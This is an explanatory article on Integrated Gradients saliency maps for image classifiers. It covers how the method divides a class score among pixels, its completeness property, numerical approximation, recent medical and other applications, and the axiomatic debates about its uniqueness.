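# Integrated Gradients saliency maps: what they show about an image classifier's decision, and how far to trust them

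## What is a saliency map, and why is a plain gradient not enough?

Integrated Gradients is a method for explaining the output of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes such as "cat" or "reflex camera". The standard account is *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), by the Google researchers Sundararajan, Taly and Yan. The method divides the classifier's score for a class among the picture's pixels, giving each pixel a positive or negative share. Software usually draws these shares as a heatmap, called a saliency map. A developer might use the map to look for faults in a model, and a doctor might use it to check which part of a scan led to a predicted diagnosis. Researchers disagree about how well the maps serve these purposes. Integrated Gradients was meant to fix the failures of two older and simpler methods, occlusion and the plain gradient.

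### From pixels to a score

To a computer, a colour picture is a list of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, and with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, the list has 150,528 entries. A classifier is a function that turns this list into one number per class. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the convolutional network, the kind of classifier that most work on saliency maps examines. Its layers slide small learned filters over the output of the layer below, and a final softmax step converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1.

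Each class's number is its score, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Some researchers use the probability as the score, while others use the raw number that enters the softmax. The two can behave differently. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman pointed out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) that a class's probability can go up merely because the raw scores of the other classes go down.

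A saliency map shows how much each pixel in a picture mattered for a classifier's score. It has the same height and width as the picture and marks each pixel's importance by brightness or colour. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, note that these maps are also called "sensitivity maps" and "pixel attribution maps". Using both names for the same maps is unfortunate because sensitivity and attribution are different.

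A saliency map explains one prediction, for one class in one image. In a photograph of a monkey holding a spoon, the map for "monkey" should differ from the map for "spoon". A map also doesn't describe the model as a whole. Even if the map for one dog picture highlights the dog's face, the same classifier may rely on the grass in another. Simonyan and colleagues used a different method to show what a network had learned about a class in general. They started from a blank image and adjusted it until the score for the class was high, and they used saliency maps only to explain the network's response to a given photograph.

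### Covering part of the picture

The most direct way to find out whether a region matters is to hide it. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across an image and recorded the classifier's probability for the correct class at each position. In this method, called occlusion, a patch's rating is the score of the intact image minus the score with the patch covered. In their photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the top prediction became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the score depended most on the wheel, although the strongest response in the network's top convolutional layer was to the lettering on the car.

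Occlusion can also reveal a fault in a classifier. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022) presents a classifier whose training photographs of cats all had a watermark in one corner. Covering that corner of a cat picture changes the prediction to "dog", while a classifier trained on clean data does not depend on that corner.

The method is slow because the classifier must run once for every position of the square. Rating each pixel of a 224-by-224 image separately takes 50,176 runs. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) reports that methods of this family can take hours for a single image. Larger steps save time but give a coarser map. The size of the square also changes the result. In that paper's example, the map concentrated on the main subject only when the squares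 were large. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on another kind of heatmap, tests squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and uses 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth.

Occlusion also misses patches that matter only jointly. Faster computers would help less with this weakness than with the computing time. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give the example of a network with two inputs, a and b, that outputs 1 when a + b is at least 1 and 0 when both inputs are 0. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough by itself. Occlusion therefore rates both inputs at zero, although removing them together reduces the output to 0. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis* (2019) describes the same failure in image classification, where several visual features may support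 one class. Removing some of them can leave the output unchanged, so all of them receive a relevance of zero.

Occlusion can also give too much credit. If an output of 1 requires both a and b, removing either one reduces it to 0, so occlusion credits each input with the full 1, for a total of 2. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016), an earlier paper by the inventors of Integrated Gradients, calls this dependence on how features combine a common pitfall of removal methods.

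In the watermark example, a finer grid causes this problem because each box hides only part of the watermark. The rest is still enough for the classifier to output "cat", so the corner drops out of the map. One could cover several boxes at once, but there are too many combinations to test them all. At the level of single pixels, a 224-by-224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs, and far more groups of three or more.

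### Rating all pixels at once

The gradient avoids the repeated runs. For each pixel value, it gives the rate at which the score changes when that value changes slightly. A network is a long chain of simple operations, so the chain rule of calculus gives all 150,528 rates in a single backward pass through the layers. Developers use this same procedure, called backpropagation, to train networks.

Simonyan and colleagues justified the gradient as a measure of importance by analogy with a linear model. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, the size of a pixel's weight would be a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it well very close to a given image, and the gradient supplies that function's weights. To make their map, Simonyan and colleagues gave each pixel the largest absolute gradient among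 its three colour values. Ancona and colleagues object that a map of absolute values doesn't distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it.

Such maps carry information about where an object is. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition and had an error rate of 46.4 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner. Their network had learned from class labels alone, without examples of object locations. But Smilkov and colleagues found that raw gradient maps look noisy and match only roughly the regions a person would pick out.

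Grad-CAM, the method from the paper mentioned above, uses gradients to mark broad regions of the image instead of single pixels. It weights each grid of filter responses in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds up the weighted grids, and enlarges the sum to the size of the image.

### Sensitivity and attribution

The analogy with a linear model hides a difficulty. Ancona and colleagues bring it out with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

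capital = 1.05 × first investment + 10 × second investment

The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar would return more in the second. But if the person invested $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. The first investment contributes more despite its smaller gradient.

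The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how the output would respond to a small change in an input. Attribution is the share of the output that each input accounts for. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while attribution is measured in units of output. For an image, sensitivity could be expressed as score per step of brightness, and attribution as score.

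Someone who wants to change a prediction while altering the image as little as possible needs sensitivity. But someone who asks why a classifier labelled a photograph "car" usually wants to know what in the picture supports that label. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) argued in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that the gradient instead shows what change would make the picture more or less car-like.

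In the investment model, multiplying each gradient by its input turns sensitivity into attribution. The same method, called gradient times input, can be applied to a network. It is exactly right for linear models, but a network combines its inputs nonlinearly, so its gradient at one point may be a poor guide to how the output reached its value. To define each feature's share of the output, most attribution methods compare the input with a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. For images, this is often an all-black picture.

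### Saturation

Sundararajan and colleagues show what goes wrong with a network that has a single input. It uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, one of the most common building blocks of neural networks. A ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The network computes

f(x) = 1 - ReLU(1 - x)

The baseline is 0 and the actual input is 2. At the baseline, 1 - x equals 1, so the ReLU returns 1 and the output is 1 - 1 = 0. As x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises at the same rate, reaching 1 at x = 1. When x is greater than 1, 1 - x is negative, so the ReLU returns 0 and the output stays at 1. At x = 2, therefore, the output is 1 and the gradient is 0.

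The gradient of 0 correctly measures sensitivity, since a small change at x = 2 does not affect the output, but it is wrong as an attribution. Moving the only input from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1, so that input must account for the whole increase. Multiplying the gradient by the input does not help, since 2 × 0 is still 0. This problem is called saturation, where the score has levelled off and the gradient has vanished even though the feature mattered. Saturation is also why occlusion failed in the network with inputs a and b, whose output is the same function with x = a + b.

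A plain gradient can understate an input's effect even when the function is smooth, so the ReLU's sharp corner is not the cause. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example of 1 - e^(-5x). From the baseline of 0 to the input of 1, the output rises by about 0.993, but the gradient at the input is only about 0.034.

Toy functions show that saturation is possible. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues tested whether it happens in a real classifier, GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers and 1,000 classes. They scaled the brightness of 30 random photographs from zero to normal and tracked the score of the top class. The score flattened for all 30, and for most of them it did so at about 20 percent of full brightness. The raw scores, before softmax squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1, flattened too, so softmax cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect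 that gradients level off once the network has learned a feature well and the image lies far from the boundary between classes. If so, a plain gradient is least informative for the classifier's most confident predictions.

One of their photographs shows a camera, which the network labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.994. Most of the pixels with high gradients lay to the left of the camera and above it. A person would find that odd, but the network might really depend on the background. A map should be judged by its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model's output depends on. Sarpong and Commey contrast faithfulness with plausibility, or agreement with human judgement, and a map can have either without the other.

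To find out, the researchers blacked out the areas to the left and above. The probability rose slightly, to 0.997, and they concluded that these areas were irrelevant. The result shows only that the network did not need them while the camera was visible, since covering a region may not lower the probability if another region provides the same evidence. Still, a map that ranks unneeded background above the camera is a poor explanation of the prediction.

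Samek and colleagues had already made this kind of check systematic. Their procedure, now known as the deletion test, removes the pixels or regions that a map ranks highest and measures how far the model's score falls. A steep fall is evidence for the map, though the score may also fall because the damaged image is unlike anything in the training data. Ancona and colleagues ran a version of the test on a handwritten zero, deleting pixels one by one. At first the score changed faster when they followed the ranking from occlusion, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from Integrated Gradients produced the larger change. This result comes from a single digit, but it fits the weakness described earlier, that occlusion is good at rating pixels in isolation and worse at finding groups that matter together.

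In the brightness experiment, the score was still rising in the dimmest versions of the photograph, and the high gradients there lay on the camera itself. They moved to the background only as the image approached full brightness and the score had almost stopped changing. Integrated Gradients therefore adds up the gradients along the whole series of images, from the black baseline to the actual photograph.

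## How does Integrated Gradients divide a score among pixels?

To get from a series of images to one number per pixel, Sundararajan and colleagues proceed in five steps:

1. Choose a baseline. For photographs they used an all-black image, which contains no object and has a score close to zero. Other baselines are possible, and they change the map.
2. Fade from the baseline to the photograph in a straight line. Each pixel value moves at a constant rate from its baseline value to its final one, and all of them arrive together. With a black baseline, the photograph simply gets brighter.
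3. For each image on this path, compute the gradient of the class's score for every pixel value.
4. Average the gradients of each pixel value over the whole path.
5. Multiply each average by the amount by which that pixel value changed between the baseline and the photograph.

The last step turns sensitivity into attribution, as multiplying by the dollars invested did in the investment model. A colour pixel has three values, so it gets three attributions, which add up to the pixel's share of the score.

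### A worked example

The saturated function from the previous section had only one input, so there was nothing to divide. A version with two inputs is

F(x₁, x₂) = 1 - ReLU(1 - x₁ - 2x₂)

Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of two pixels, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an image of (1, 1). At the baseline, the ReLU returns 1, so the score is 0. At the image, the ReLU's input is 1 - 1 - 2 = -2, so it returns 0 and the score is 1. Integrated Gradients divides this increase of 1 between the two pixels.

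Neither of the older methods can do it. Because of saturation, the gradient at (1, 1) and occlusion both rate each pixel at zero.

On the path from the baseline to the image, both pixels have the same brightness, α, which grows from 0 to 1. The score is 3α until α reaches 1/3, and after that it stays at 1. During the first third of the path, the gradient is 1 for the first pixel and 2 for the second, and after that both gradients are 0. Averaged over the whole path, the gradients are 1/3 and 2/3. Each pixel's brightness changes by 1, so these averages are also the attributions, and they add up to 1.

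If the second pixel had a brightness of only 0.5 in the image, the score would level off halfway along the path, and the average gradients would be 1/2 and 1. Multiplying these by the changes in brightness, 1 and 0.5, would give each pixel an attribution of 1/2. The attributions are equal because the second pixel has twice the effect per unit of brightness but changes half as much.

### The formula

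In general, the attribution of the i-th pixel value is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ - x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x - x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The function F takes an image and returns the score of the chosen class. The image x and the baseline x′ are lists of numbers, and xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the i-th numbers in those lists. The position on the path is α, which runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The picture at that position is x′ + α(x - x′). At α = 0.25, for instance, every pixel value is a quarter of the way from its baseline value to its value in the image.

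The fraction with the ∂ signs is the gradient for the i-th value. The integral adds up these gradients over the whole path, from α = 0 to α = 1. Because this range has length 1, the integral equals the average gradient.

### Why the attributions add up

The attributions always add up to the score of the image minus the score of the baseline:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) - F(x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It follows from the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) be the score at position α on the path, so that g(0) is the score of the baseline and g(1) is the score of the image. When α grows by a tiny amount, the i-th pixel value changes by (xᵢ - x′ᵢ) times that amount. Its effect on the score is this change times its gradient. By the chain rule, the effects of all the pixel values add up:

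dg/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ - x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x - x′)) / ∂xᵢ

We integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. Integrating the rate at which g changes gives its total change, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the left side becomes g(1) - g(0), which is F(x) - F(x′). On the right, (xᵢ - x′ᵢ) does not depend on α, so it can move outside the integral. Each term then becomes IGᵢ(x), which completes the proof.

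In the example, the score rises at a rate of 3 for a third of the path, so it rises by 1 in total. The first pixel contributes 1 to that rate and the second contributes 2. The proof requires a score that never jumps and a gradient that exists almost everywhere. Networks built from ReLUs meet these conditions. Their gradient is undefined at corners, like the one at α = 1/3, but a single point adds nothing to an integral.

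The plain gradient has no such guarantee. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017), a post by the method's inventors on the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, describes a photograph that a network labelled "fireboat" with a probability of 0.999961. Multiplying each pixel value by its gradient and adding up the results gave only 0.000046, which left nearly all of the score unaccounted for.

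Completeness fixes the sum of the pixels' scores, but not how that sum is divided among them. In the example, scores of 1/2 and 1/2 would also add up to 1. Justifying 1/3 and 2/3 therefore requires further axioms about how a fair division should behave.

### How many steps are enough?

A real network is too complicated for anyone to solve the integral by hand, so software approximates it. It computes the gradient at m equally spaced points and takes the average:

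IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ - x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ [∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x - x′)) / ∂xᵢ], for k = 1, 2, …, m

With a black baseline and only one step, Integrated Gradients is the same as an older method, gradient times input (Cui and Fan, 2026, *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*).

With five steps, the points in the example are at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Only the first comes before the score levels off at α = 1/3. The average gradients are therefore 1/5 and 2/5, and the attributions of 0.2 and 0.4 add up to 0.6 instead of 1. The missing 0.4 is the rise in the score between α = 0.2 and α = 1/3. The approximation omits this rise because it uses the gradient at α = 0.4, which is zero, for the whole interval from 0.2 to 0.4. With fifty steps, 16 of the points come before α = 1/3, and the attributions add up to 0.96.

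| Steps | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Exact integral | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Completeness thus lets developers test the approximation by adding up the attributions and comparing the sum with the difference between the two scores. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for smooth functions, the gap equals the error in the approximated path integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5 percent. They advise checking the sum and using more steps if it is too far off. In the example, 20 steps would fail this test and 50 would pass.

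Sundararajan and colleagues (2016) give a real example from a model that predicts the next word of a sentence. After "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307. The word "more" received an attribution of 0.6609 and "claimed" 0.1890, while "the" and "shareholders" received -0.1814 and -0.1363. The four attributions add up to 0.5322, within 0.3 percent of the probability.

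The range of 20 to 300 steps is a rule of thumb, and some networks need far more. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system because its output was highly nonlinear. According to a tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, an accurate result can take thousands. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps on four language models, and settled on 500 for three of them and 1,000 for the fourth. The number needed can also vary within one study. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five.

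A better choice of points can reduce the error. The *Integrated Gradients* documentation for Captum, a popular implementation, lists 50 steps and Gauss-Legendre quadrature as the defaults. This method uses unequally spaced points with different weights. With only five points, it gives the two pixels in the example about 0.36 and 0.72, for a sum of 1.07, which is much closer to 1 than the 0.6 from equal steps. Captum can also report the gap between the sum and the score difference, but only if the user requests it.

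Errors in different pixels can cancel, so a small gap does not prove that each attribution is accurate. For the function x₁²/2 + x₂ - x₂²/2, again with a baseline of (0, 0) and an image of (1, 1), the exact attributions are 1/2 and 1/2. A single step gives 1 and 0, which have the same sum. The heatmap can also be right when the gap is large. With five steps, the sum in the main example was 40 percent too low, but the second pixel still had twice the attribution of the first, so a heatmap scaled to its brightest pixel would have looked the same as the exact one. It is therefore worth checking whether the map itself stops changing as the number of steps grows.

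Fifty steps take about fifty times as much computation as a plain gradient, though still far less than covering every pixel in turn. The amount of computation matters more for very large images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for microscope slides, notes that researchers usually run the calculation separately on each tile of a slide and then combine the results.

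### What the inventors showed

Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to GoogLeNet, using a black baseline and the score of the top class. They compared each map with one made by multiplying the image by its plain gradient, and judged that Integrated Gradients better reflected the image's distinctive features.

The fireboat photograph shows why the two maps differ. The plain gradient highlighted pixels below a bridge, though those pixels had no obvious connection with the label. The gradients were highest on the boat and its spout of water only in dim versions of the photograph, as with the camera. According to the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, the gradients were much larger in the dim versions, so the boat and the water dominate the sum.

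The blog also applies the method to misclassified images, making maps for the wrong label the network chose. In two puzzling cases, the maps highlighted blurry shapes that looked like a walking stick and a vacuum cleaner. The inventors suggested that training the network on such images as negative examples might fix the errors.

These maps are copies of the photograph in which each pixel is dimmed or preserved according to the sum of the absolute values of its three colour attributions. Because absolute values have no sign, the maps cannot show which pixels counted against the label. They also contain the photograph's own shapes, which can make them look more meaningful than the attributions alone would.

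Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the eye. On a photograph of a retina, they coloured positive attributions green and negative ones red, and marked the lesions that a person could see. The attributions were concentrated in a few spots that seemed to be lesions, with positive values around the edges and negative values inside. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion.

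The formula doesn't fully support that conclusion. With a black baseline, pixels can only get brighter along the path, so a negative attribution means brightening those pixels lowered the score on average. This could happen if the network used a dark interior as evidence of disease. The single retinal example also can't show whether such maps help doctors. A later trial with eye doctors examined that question.

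The inventors judged all of these maps by eye. In 2016 they had acknowledged that looking at many maps is a subjective process, "prone to interpretation and cherry-picking". That year they had also compared Integrated Gradients with the plain gradient on GoogLeNet in two tests. In the first, on 150 images, they blacked out the 5,000 highest-ranked pixels, about 10 percent of each image, in batches of 100. The score fell further when they used the ranking from Integrated Gradients. In the second, on another 100 images, they measured how much of the attribution lay inside a hand-drawn box around the object. The share was higher for Integrated Gradients in 82 images, and the average difference across all 100 was 8.4 percentage points in its favor.

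These results favour the new method, but Sundararajan and colleagues saw weaknesses in both tests. The deletion test has the usual problem that it creates unnatural images. The box test assumes that the evidence is on the object, but a network may also use the context, such as the leaf under a butterfly. They used only images where covering the box sharply reduced the score, which makes the assumption safer but leaves out the cases where context matters most. By 2017 they had concluded that no test they could think of could show whether a bad result came from the map, the model or the damage to the image, and they turned to axioms instead.

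The researchers' most convincing practical success with Integrated Gradients came from chemistry. In a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, several carbon atoms received exactly the same attribution, 0.0043, although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers inspected the network's design and confirmed that the attributions reflected a real limitation. The network had only one convolution layer, so it did not fully combine information about neighbouring atoms.

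### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the method widely, especially on medical images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features*, applied it to RETFound, a model pretrained on about 1.6 million retinal images. Their baseline was a uniform image in the average colour of a large photo collection. They computed attributions for the gap between the raw scores of the top two classes, averaged them over 12 noisy copies of the image, and kept only the positive values. For a healthy retina, the map highlighted broad areas away from the blood vessels.

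Li and colleagues call this map qualitative evidence, and their stronger evidence comes from changing the images. When they standardised the colour, contrast and brightness of the background but left the vessels unchanged, RETFound's accuracy fell from 80.6 to 68.2 percent. This supports the idea that the model uses more than the vessels, though the background may include real signs of disease.

In *Transfer Learning from One Cancer to Another via Deep Learning Domain Adaptation*, Cheung, Savine and colleagues (2026) used 100 steps and an average-colour baseline to examine a cancer classifier. On a slide of breast tissue, the positive attributions fell on dark, densely packed cell nuclei, which doctors also look for. The researchers took this as a reason to trust the model. But they illustrate the pattern with one slide, and a match with medical expectations is evidence that the map is plausible,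 which doesn't make it faithful to the model.

Some current maps lack completeness, the property that set Integrated Gradients apart. *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies*, a study of brain scans in Parkinson's disease, chose the method partly for this property. The researchers used a black baseline and 50 steps, then squared the attributions and averaged them over five noisy copies. Squaring removes the signs, so the values no longer add up to the score difference. Li and colleagues' map also loses completeness because it leaves out the negative values. Such maps may still show where the large attributions are, but a reader can't treat their values as shares of the score.

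Other researchers use the maps to look for something new. *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections* (Klein, Ziegler and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to recognise type 2 diabetes in tissue from 100 living donors. The researchers used Integrated Gradients, among other methods, to find the regions that mattered. They point out that such methods show which regions are important but not why, so they measured features of the tissue, such as the size of fat-cell clusters, and tested statistically whether these were associated with the disease.

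In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) divide each pixel's Integrated Gradients attribution among the routes its signal can take through the network to the output. The contributions of all a pixel's routes add up to its attribution. This division can reveal strong positive and negative effects that cancel out, making the pixel appear to be of little importance on an ordinary map.

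The method also works on inputs other than images, as long as the model has gradients. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, used it on brain-wave recordings from 140 people, half of them with depression. Its ranking of the electrodes was close to Grad-CAM's but much less similar to that of DeepSHAP, another attribution method. The researchers describe their findings as exploratory. *GRIPHIN* applies Integrated Gradients to predictions of how strongly drugs bind to their targets, and *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability* uses it to highlight words in clinical documents.

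Results for large language models are mixed. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that Integrated Gradients performs poorly on them, giving too much weight to the earliest words of a text. Gradients near the baseline are large and dominate the sum, even though the inputs there are unlike anything in the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a model trained to fill in masked words, and takes the mask as the baseline. The model has learned to treat a mask as missing information, so the path starts from a kind of input that appeared in its training.

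## What do the method's axioms guarantee, and what do they leave open?

An axiom here is a rule that every fair division of a score should follow. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms when experiments could not settle whether a map was good. A proof requires no test images and holds for every model that meets its conditions. They concluded that their axioms rule out errors from the attribution method itself, so an odd map would have to result from the model or the data. Later researchers found gaps in the proofs and asked whether a method that satisfies the axioms gives people the information they want.

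### The axioms

The method is based on six axioms. One is completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the classifier's scores for the image and the baseline. The other five are sensitivity (a), sensitivity (b), implementation invariance, linearity and symmetry.

Sensitivity (a) requires a non-zero attribution for a feature if the image and the baseline differ only in that feature and have different scores. The plain gradient violates this rule for the function 1 - ReLU(1 - x), because it is 0 where the function is saturated. Integrated Gradients always satisfies it. The formula multiplies by the change in each feature, so unchanged features get zero, and by completeness the changed feature must receive the whole difference in score.

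Sensitivity (b), also called the dummy axiom, requires a feature's attribution to be zero if the score never depends on that feature. For F(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁, the attribution to x₂ must be zero. Some well-known methods fail this axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, tested a version of SHAP, a popular family of attribution methods, on a linear model of diabetes with ten features. It gave non-zero attributions to all seven features that the model ignored.

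Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same attributions, however differently their developers built them. Sundararajan and colleagues give this pair:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) - 1 - ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ - 1) - ReLU(x₂))

Both networks return 0 when x₁ is below 1, and they agree on every other input too. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 1, and Integrated Gradients assigns 1.5 to x₁ and -0.5 to x₂ for either network. DeepLIFT, developed by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each unit's value at the input with its value at the baseline and multiplies the resulting ratios layer by layer. It gives 1.5 and -0.5 for f, but 2 and -1 for g. Gradients obey the chain rule, so they don't depend on how the function is split into layers, but ratios of large changes don't generally obey it. Because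 the axiom requires the same map for any two networks that compute the same function, a map can show how the output depends on the input, but not how the network computes it.

If a developer averages the scores of two classifiers, linearity requires each pixel's attribution in the averaged model to be the average of its attributions in the two classifiers. A pixel with an attribution of 0.2 in one and 0.4 in the other must have an attribution of 0.3 in the averaged model.

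The symmetry axiom requires two inputs to get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the score and they have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline. For example, if the score is (x₁ + x₂)² and the baseline is (0, 0), the score at (1, 1) is 4 and each input must get 2.

### From cost sharing to a straight line

Economists had already worked on a very similar problem. When several towns build a joint water supply, they need a rule for dividing the total cost, which depends on how much water each town demands. The cost function corresponds to the classifier, each town's demand to a pixel value, and each town's payment to an attribution. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients is the same calculation as the Aumann-Shapley method, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974.

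A path method moves the inputs from the baseline to their final values along some route, and credits each input with the changes in the score that its own movement causes. Integrated Gradients is the path method whose route is a straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues stated that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance, citing a theorem about path methods that the economist Eric Friedman proved in 2004.

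They then used symmetry to choose among the paths. An example is the function F = x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, draw the path inside a square and show that the first input's attribution is the area below the path and the second's is the area above it. A straight diagonal cuts the square in half, so each input gets 1/2. Along the curve x₂ = x₁², the areas are 1/3 and 2/3, although the two inputs play identical roles in F.

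An S-shaped path could still have equal areas above and below the diagonal. For such a path, the proof uses another symmetric function that changes only while the path is on one side of the diagonal. Every path that leaves the diagonal fails to preserve symmetry for some such function. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore called the straight line the canonical choice and Integrated Gradients the only path method that preserves symmetry.

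### Gaps in the proof, and a repair

The symmetry axiom is too weak for this conclusion. It applies only to inputs that have equal values, and most pairs of pixels in a photograph have different values. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that preserves symmetry but is straight only when the two values match, and curved when they differ. For the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 0.5), this path gives attributions of about 0.23 and 0.27, while the straight line gives 0.25 each. They admit that the path is artificial and see no reason to use it in practice.

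They also corrected the conditions for completeness. A gradient that exists at almost every input doesn't guarantee completeness, because the path can run entirely through inputs where the gradient doesn't exist. For example, the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) exists nowhere on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the two inputs are equal at every point on it.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) found a deeper problem with using Friedman's theorem. Friedman assumed that extra demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share. Neither assumption holds for a classifier, whose score can fall as a pixel gets brighter and whose attributions can be negative. Without these assumptions, the four axioms also allow paths that overshoot and turn back.

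For example, suppose F = x₁x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (0.5, 1). The path first raises x₁ to 1, which leaves the score at 0. It then raises x₂ to 1, which brings the score to 1, and finally lowers x₁ to 0.5, which brings the score down to 0.5. The attributions are therefore -0.5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. They correctly sum to the total change in score, 0.5, but x₁ gets a negative share even though raising it never lowers the score. No path without reversals could produce that result, so the theorem as Sundararajan and colleagues stated it is false.

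Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the argument by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative if moving the inputs from the baseline towards their final values can never lower the score. Every method that satisfies this axiom along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) is a path method whose path never reverses direction in any input, or an average of such methods. To prove this, they add a linear function steep enough to stop the score from ever falling, apply Friedman's theorem to the sum, and use linearity to subtract the added function's attributions. Their proof covers smooth models, and they extend it to ReLU networks under a further condition on the paths.

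This still leaves many paths. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) used affine scale invariance to narrow them to one. This axiom requires attributions to stay the same when an input's units change, such as when a temperature is converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The path must therefore have the same shape for every input, apart from stretching. For example, the input (1, 0.5) can be rescaled to (1, 1), where symmetry requires a straight path, so the path to (1, 0.5) must also be straight. Among methods that use a single path without reversals, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

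The same paper reaches Integrated Gradients from other starting points:

- Proportionality can replace symmetry, together with linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity and affine scale invariance. When the score depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each attribution must be proportional to its input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that this makes more sense for investors sharing a profit than for the features of a model.
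- Symmetric monotonicity works with linearity, completeness and sensitivity (b). If one input's gradient is never greater than another's, its attribution per unit of change must not be greater either. The rule applies even when the two inputs belong to different models.
- A rule for products of powers is enough for smooth functions that polynomials approximate well. For x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂ with both inputs at 2, the rule gives the first input 100/101 of the score and the second 1/101, because the first enters the product a hundred times.

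These proofs strongly support the uniqueness claim, but each depends on an axiom that a reader could reasonably reject. In the last example, setting either input to zero removes the whole score, so an equal split would also be defensible. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists. Economists have shown that no cost-sharing rule can have every desirable property, and the same may be true of attribution methods.

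Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, go further and argue that the axioms are too restrictive. They prove that any method with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) equals the gradient multiplied by the change in the input, plus a remainder. If the attributions also vary smoothly with the model, the remainder is small when the model is nearly linear. They worry that all such methods therefore inherit the faults of gradient times input. This is hard to assess for image classifiers, because the bound they prove on the remainder grows with the number of features and the curvature of the model. Gradient times input accounted for almost none of the score in the fireboat photograph, which shows how much it can differ from Integrated Gradients. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only the linearity axiom. They define attributions for functions that are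 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and build more complicated models from these.

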